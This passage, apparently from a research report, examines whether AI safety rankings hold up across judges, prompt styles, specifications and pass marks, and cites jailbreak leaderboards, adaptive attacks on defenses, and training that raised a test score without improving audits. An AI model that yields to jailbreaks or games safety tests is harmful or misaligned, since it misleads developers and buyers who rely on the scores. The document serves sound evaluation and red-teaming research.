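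Detailed instructions may also have helped the judges agree. The Bengali judges had four categories and 17 rules for borderline cases, and the EmbodiSafety judges compared each response with a reference answer, one element at a time. Neither study tested a vaguer rubric, so we don't know how much the instructions contributed. Because the judges shared instructions, there is also a limit to what we can conclude from their agreement. Two human annotators of the Bengali responses agreed less (kappa of 0.586) than the two AI judges did, which suggests that the judges partly share a convention that people would dispute.

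The Bengali ranking was much less stable when the prompts changed. Each request appeared in several styles, including direct English and formal newspaper Bengali. The published rates imply a rho of 0.64 between the rankings for those two styles.

| Model | Direct English | Formal Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4% | 42.5% |

Gemini looks safer by 37 points in English and less safe by 45 points in formal Bengali. With about 170 prompts in each style, the standard errors are below 5 points, so both differences are at least eight times what chance would typically produce. The reversal is real, and adding a second judge could not have revealed it.

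### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equally safe

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of models that scored within 2 points of each other on benchmarks from a public leaderboard. For four of the pairs, the benchmark clearly had too few questions to separate the models reliably. For another pair, the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off under one statistical test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054).

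Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two models are alike. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The starting assumption is that the models differ by at least that much, and the tester rejects it only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction.)

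Suppose two models each respond harmfully to 36 of 400 separate prompts. The measured difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −3.3 to +3.3 points. The models count as equivalent with a margin of 4 points but not with a margin of 2. If their true rates are equal, the tester needs about 3,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points.

The right margin depends on the harm being measured. A margin of two percentage points may be acceptable when both models give mildly bad advice 10% of the time. But when one model helps with weapons in 1% of cases, the same margin could allow a replacement that does so almost three times as often. A developer who wants to switch to a cheaper safeguard needs only a one-sided test showing that the new one isn't worse by more than the margin.

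Neuhof and Benjamini instead use a margin to keep a large benchmark from turning trivial differences into separate ranks. They test whether one model beats another by more than 2 points. If the test doesn't show that it does, the gap could still exceed 2 points, because there may have been too little data to detect it.

### Searching until something reverses

The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more reversals will appear by chance. Take the two models at 8% and 10% again, with 400 separate prompts each. A single test ranks them in the wrong order 16% of the time, but across twelve independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is about 88%. Configurations that reuse the same prompts or responses share much of their random error, so the real figure is usually lower, but it still rises with every configuration added.

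Zhang's reversal percentages have this problem, because any two of the twelve wordings can produce a reversal by ranking the models differently, and there are 66 such pairs of wordings. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 had the highest percentage, but in the original data Sonnet looked less safe than GLM-5 under only two wordings, by 1.8 and 0.2 points. The reversal rate in *SafetyRepro* is less affected, because it is a share of configurations and doesn't automatically grow as more are added.

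Searching through pairs of models has the same effect. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, so if all of them were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce seven or eight false differences on average. Holm's correction, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/153, the next smallest with 0.05/152, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false difference at or below 5%. Someone who cares only about the rank of a single model needs to correct only for its 17 comparisons.

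In the Bengali results, the reversal between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini is weak evidence of a real one. Haiku gave partly or fully harmful responses to 17.1% of prompts and GPT-5-mini to 41.4%, but if only fully harmful responses count, Haiku's rate is higher, at 5.5% compared with 3.4%. This gap of 2.1 points is about two standard errors if the models' failures are unrelated. That would count as significant for a pair chosen in advance, but this pair was picked out of 153 because it reversed. The reversal between Gemini and Llama is large enough that it would remain significant after correction for every pair of models and every pair of prompt styles.

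A researcher who doesn't know in advance where to look can search for reversals in half of the prompts and test only those reversals on the other half. New models can also be used for the test. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks, after adjusting for knowledge. Before extending the sample to 25 models, they set 0.30 as the minimum correlation for pursuing the result. The correlation fell to 0.23 in the larger sample, and they ran no more models on R-Judge.

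## What should be checked before a ranking informs a deployment decision?

Before a company releases a model or buys a safeguard because it ranks above another, it needs to know whether other reasonable tests would give the same order. The reversals in the previous sections suggest eight checks. Few claims need all eight, because adaptive attacks matter mainly for defenses and alarm rates only for detectors.

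| Check | What it can catch | Cost | Result that should block the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition of the harm and the attacker | Scores that measure different things | Staff time, no model runs | The systems faced different definitions, or many prompts don't fit the definition |
| Judge error rates for each system | A judge that misses more harm from one system | Hundreds of human labels | Correcting the scores changes the order |
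| Specification curve | An order that depends on format, software or scoring | Almost nothing for rescoring, many times the original test for new runs | A reasonable specification clearly reverses the order |
| Success against number of attempts | Success rates that cross as attempts increase | Many responses per prompt | The order changes within the number of attempts a real attacker could make |
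| Adaptive attacks on defenses | A defense that recognizes only known attacks | Expert time and computing power | The lead disappears under the stronger attack |
| Audits unlike the training cases | Training that improves only the test score | New scenarios and people to review them | The test score improves but the audit results don't |
| Detector results at the intended operating point | A good average that hides poor results when alarms must be rare | Up to 100,000 harmless examples for very low alarm rates | The other detector catches more at the alarm rate the team can handle |
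| Rank intervals | A lead that comes from luck | A short calculation on existing results | The interval for the difference includes zero |

Each check would have exposed a problem described earlier. Only one of the ten political prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. Schwinn and colleagues' correction for false alarms moved one attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations that Li and colleagues tried ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority. One jailbreak method looked better than an older one, but it had 392 responses per request while the older method had one. PIGuard fell from first to last of seven defenses when He and colleagues used adaptive attacks. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but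 not the audit results. At a 1% false positive rate, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe caught more than twice as many attacks on Llama-3 as MTK did, despite a lower AUROC. In Xu and colleagues' resamples, each of the two joint leaders came first less than a third of the time.

### Definitions and judge errors

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers write down a precise definition of what they are measuring and compare only quantities of the same kind. Testers should also check that complying with each prompt would be harmful by that definition. Finally, they should report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method, and correct the scores if the errors differ much.

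Reading the prompts takes little time and can keep a study from measuring the wrong thing, even when its plan was registered in advance. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, then realized that they asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention (a standard component of language models). Gringras kept them as a control and added a real sycophancy test.

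Testers also need to save detailed data. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that without it, faults in definitions and judging are often impossible to correct afterwards. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not enough.

To check the automatic judges used for FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses from four models, with two people independently labelling a fifth of them, and published error rates by model and type of harm. The judges wrongly flagged 4.6% of unsuccessful attacks on Gemini and less than 3% of those on every other model. The error rates are less informative for the Claude and GPT models because attacks on them rarely succeeded, so a random sample contains few successes that the judges could miss. In general, the safer a model is, the more responses people have to label to find out how much harm the judge misses.

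### Specification curves

A specification is one complete set of choices about how to run a test and analyze the results. A specification curve shows the results of every reasonable specification, sorted from lowest to highest. For a ranking, each result is the gap between two systems, and if the curve crosses zero, their order depends on the specification.

Gringras used such a curve to check the finding that map-reduce, which splits a question among sub-agents, lowers safety scores. The main curve had 18 specifications, combining three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe response in all 18, by between 27% and 49%. A broader curve varied nine choices, and the effect was in the same direction in 249 of its 256 specifications for map-reduce.

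The results for the critic scaffold, in which a second copy of the model reviews the first answer, were much less consistent. It lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis but significantly improved it in about 74% of the specifications in the broader curve. Someone who saw only one specification could have concluded either that the scaffold improves safety or that it reduces it.

How much work this check takes depends on which choices are varied. Gringras produced the main curve without new responses, by varying only which saved data to include and how to count them. Changing the prompt or the software means running the models again. Li and colleagues needed roughly half a million answers to test three small models on five benchmarks.

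No curve covers every choice. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance, which would allow more than 500 million combinations even with only two options each, so the tester has to select some, preferably before seeing any results. Li and colleagues fixed their rules in a dated version of their code and allowed a setting only if it had precedent in benchmarks, test software or related research. They also disclose what they decided later, including which pairs of models to highlight. Gringras filed the plan with an outside registry, which is stronger evidence that the plan came before the results because the researcher doesn't control the record.

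Gringras also calls for three checks before deployment. Testers should report both multiple-choice and open-ended results for every benchmark. They should test models meant to work as agents in at least one scaffold that breaks up the task, such as map-reduce. Auditors should measure how many of the safety-critical instructions reach the sub-agents. Gringras rates the cost of the second check as medium and the other two as low. These checks are worth adding for a model that many companies will use in different ways. But Gringras goes too far in calling scores in one format uninterpretable, since a company that offers only a chat window can learn what it needs from open-ended answers alone.

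### Disclosure cards

A specification curve is of little use to readers who see only the final score. Li and colleagues propose publishing a one-page record, the GRID card, with each model's score on a benchmark. It would contain:

- the exact settings, down to the version of the model's weights
- the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores under a named set of other settings
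- how often the model would switch between pass and fail, at thresholds set by someone else
- how stable the ranking is among a declared list of models
- what the tester did not vary

The card would show a buyer that a two-point lead comes from a test whose scores vary by 40 points. Li and colleagues call it a starting point for researchers. A version for regulators would also need to cover the product around the model, including its system prompt, filters and region.

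A complete card can still describe a faulty test, so someone also has to read a sample of the model's inputs and outputs. When Li and colleagues audited their own code, they found eight errors. The worst one cut off the end of long prompts, so in some configurations the model never saw the question. After they fixed the errors, one of Yi's scores changed by 51 points, and Yi gained 3.5 points on average while the other two models lost up to one point. A card for the old version would have listed the intended settings accurately without revealing these errors.

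Gringras proposes a similar scorecard, which shows how each way of running a model changes its results on each benchmark. Gringras deliberately leaves out an overall score.

### Reporting a partial order

A numbered list orders every pair of systems, even those whose order depends on the specification. A partial order ranks A above B only if A wins under every specification that the agreed rules allow, and it leaves the other pairs unranked. The reversal rate that Li and colleagues define works as a quick test, because a pair with any rate above zero must stay unranked.

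Requiring a model to win under most specifications, rather than all of them, can produce a cycle in which no model is safest. Suppose three specifications rank models A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Requiring a win under every specification prevents such cycles, because if A always beats B and B always beats C, then A always beats C.

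The table uses Gringras's published results for three models as an example. It shows the percentage of safe answers to multiple-choice questions about bias, truthfulness and sycophancy. Gringras ran each model in four ways, and either counted unreadable answers as unsafe or excluded them.

| How the model ran | Unreadable answers | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
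| Asked directly | Unsafe | 84.5 | 77.4 | 71.3 |
| Asked directly | Left out | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.6 |
| With simple tools | Unsafe | 83.3 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| With simple tools | Left out | 83.5 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| With a critic | Unsafe | 83.5 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| With a critic | Left out | 83.7 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| Map-reduce | Unsafe | 69.8 | 66.0 | 48.1 |
| Map-reduce | Left out | 74.0 | 66.6 | 48.7 |

Opus comes first in all eight rows. GPT-5.2 is ahead of DeepSeek in six rows and behind in two, so the partial order puts Opus above both but doesn't rank them against each other. A company that wants the highest score on these questions would choose Opus under any of the eight specifications, even though the order of the other two models changes.

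If Opus is too expensive, the decision depends on the product. With a critic, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are so close that the company could reasonably choose on price. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 leads by about 18 points, and how unreadable answers are treated makes no difference.

DeepSeek's two leads, of 0.3 and 0.8 points, are smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points. A tester could ignore leads that small and rank GPT-5.2 above DeepSeek. That is reasonable for a single pair, but with several models the ignored differences can add up and again produce a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

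The partial order also depends on which measures are considered admissible. On the sycophancy questions alone, GPT-5.2 beats Opus by 13.6 points under map-reduce. A company that cares mainly about sycophancy and might use map-reduce should therefore leave Opus and GPT-5.2 unranked too.

### Does a pass mark avoid the problem?

Many release decisions don't use a ranking. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Unlike a ranking, an absolute standard can stop a model that is safer than all its competitors but still not safe enough. However, the score that the developer compares with the standard depends on the same measurement choices as a ranking.

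Suppose the company in the example above required 70% safe answers. Opus has the same rank in all eight rows, but it would pass in only seven. With map-reduce, it would fail if unreadable answers counted as unsafe (69.8%) and pass if they didn't (74.0%).

In Li and colleagues' results for ToxiGen, the flip rate (the chance that two configurations give opposite verdicts on a model) depends heavily on the pass mark.

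| Pass mark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 25.4% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| 80% | 47.9% | 28.4% | 50.3% |

With a pass mark of 50%, all three models pass under all 48 configurations, even though their order changes between configurations. This consistency means little, because each model's lowest score was 50.5%, which is probably what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. A higher pass mark is closer to the models' typical scores of 76% to 81%, where small changes in the test decide whether a model passes.

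Errors that leave a ranking intact can also change which models pass a fixed limit. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 3% of harmless ones, regardless of which model wrote them. A model that responds harmfully 4% of the time would score 6.5% on average, and one that does so 2% of the time would score 4.7%. The order is correct, but with a limit of 5%, the first model fails when it should pass.

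FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with the leaderboard, is an absolute standard for resistance to jailbreaks. A model passes if no known or easily found attack built from a set of 67 common techniques reliably gets it to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks up-to-date safeguards, but that passing doesn't prove a model is secure. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a developer whose model passes still needs to run an adaptive test.

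The leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak is stricter in biology than in hacking, because the judges missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in hacking. If those rates applied to every attack, a biology attack that always worked would score 67% and miss the threshold, while a hacking attack would meet it by working about 85% of the time. The rates must vary between attacks, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in hacking.

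The Minimal Standard is also relative to industry practice. It requires defenses that several developers already use, so it will become stricter as the industry improves. This is fair to developers, who can see that others have met it, but the industry's best practice may still not be enough for the most dangerous models.

A developer can treat a pass mark as another system in the partial order, so that a model passes only if it beats the mark under every admissible specification. Holding a model back should require less evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible. If a tester gets instructions for a weapon from the model and an expert confirms that they work, the developer has a reason to delay the release whatever the model's score or rank.

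### What current rules and company policies require

Official documents give more guidance on running a test than on deciding whether a comparison is good enough to act on. The main US document on benchmarks is AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that NIST, the national standards agency, released as an initial draft on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists its three parts as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton, quotes the draft's statement that it focuses on capabilities and recommends making reliability a separate objective. According to Gringras, neither AI 800-2 nor the EU's AI Act requires testers to report both question formats. The Act calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" in high-risk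 systems, wording that doesn't specify how to measure these properties.

NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for the uncertainty in benchmark scores and applies them to 22 leading AI models. It is the closest official counterpart to the check on rank intervals. NIST is still adding guidance and opened another draft for comment on November 24 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the framework's text or metrics, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a result under it would hold up.

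Guidance on safeguards is less settled. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that excludes safeguard testing, agent testing and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes general principles for testing protections against misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

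The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and to run valid, reproducible evaluations. These criteria are absolute, but the code also has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. That comparison ranks two models based partly on benchmark scores, so the checks in this section apply to it.

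METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counted twelve companies with published policies on how they will evaluate and limit severe risks from their models. These policies typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and list the protections a model needs once it reaches them, so a model's rank among competitors usually plays little part. Gringras notes that Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began to use scaffolds in tests of dangerous capabilities, but not in the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness benchmarks that companies publish with their models. A buyer who compares those published scores therefore gets less protection from the companies' policies than the word "safety" suggests.

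### Cost, gaming and empty rankings

Developers can limit the delay that eight checks would add to every release. Several checks take almost no work, and a developer can stop as soon as one of them blocks the claim. Larger checks can run in stages. Trying all of Timm and colleagues' attacks on every request would have meant 540,000 combinations per model. Their first stage needed 60,000, and an attack with a measured success rate of 75% would fail that stage only about 3% of the time. A developer can also skip a check if no plausible result would change the decision, as when two models are so close that the developer will choose on price anyway.

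Gaming is harder to prevent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that whoever chooses the other settings to report can game their disclosure card. Adding settings to a partial order can only remove rankings, so a developer with a fragile lead would choose a narrow range and a competitor would want a wide one. Li and colleagues propose having an authority other than the company making the claim oversee the card. That authority could ask both developers to nominate settings before anyone sees results, and admit those that match a product or a realistic attack.

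Fixing the rules in advance also makes it harder to dismiss inconvenient results by citing implausible configurations. Reporting results with and without the disputed settings, as Li and colleagues do, helps in the same way. How plausible a configuration is depends on the threat. A prompt that no ordinary customer would write is a poor reason to reject a ranking for everyday use, but a good reason to reject a ranking of misuse risk, because attackers look for the configuration that works best for them.

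With enough specifications, there may be no ranking left. This happened on four of the five benchmarks that Li and colleagues tested. Three models have six possible orders, and A comes before B in exactly three of them. If four or more different orders occur, at least one must therefore put B before A, and the same holds for every other pair. Four, five or six orders occurred on every benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, so on those four no pair can be ranked. (Li and colleagues broke exact ties alphabetically when they counted orders, so some of these reversals could be ties.)

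Other rankings are more stable. Gringras published results like those in the table for two more models, and six of the ten pairs among the five models keep their order in all eight specifications. When Zhang tried twelve wordings of the judge's instructions, only two of 15 pairs changed order. Li and colleagues' three models are close in size and ability, so their unstable order isn't surprising.

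If no pair of models keeps its order across the specifications, the developer can drop the specifications that don't apply and make a narrower claim, such as that one model is safer when it answers in free text without a scaffold. This is legitimate if the product works that way. If it doesn't, the test gives no reason to prefer either model on safety, and the buyer can choose on other grounds, provided both models meet an absolute standard for the harms that matter.
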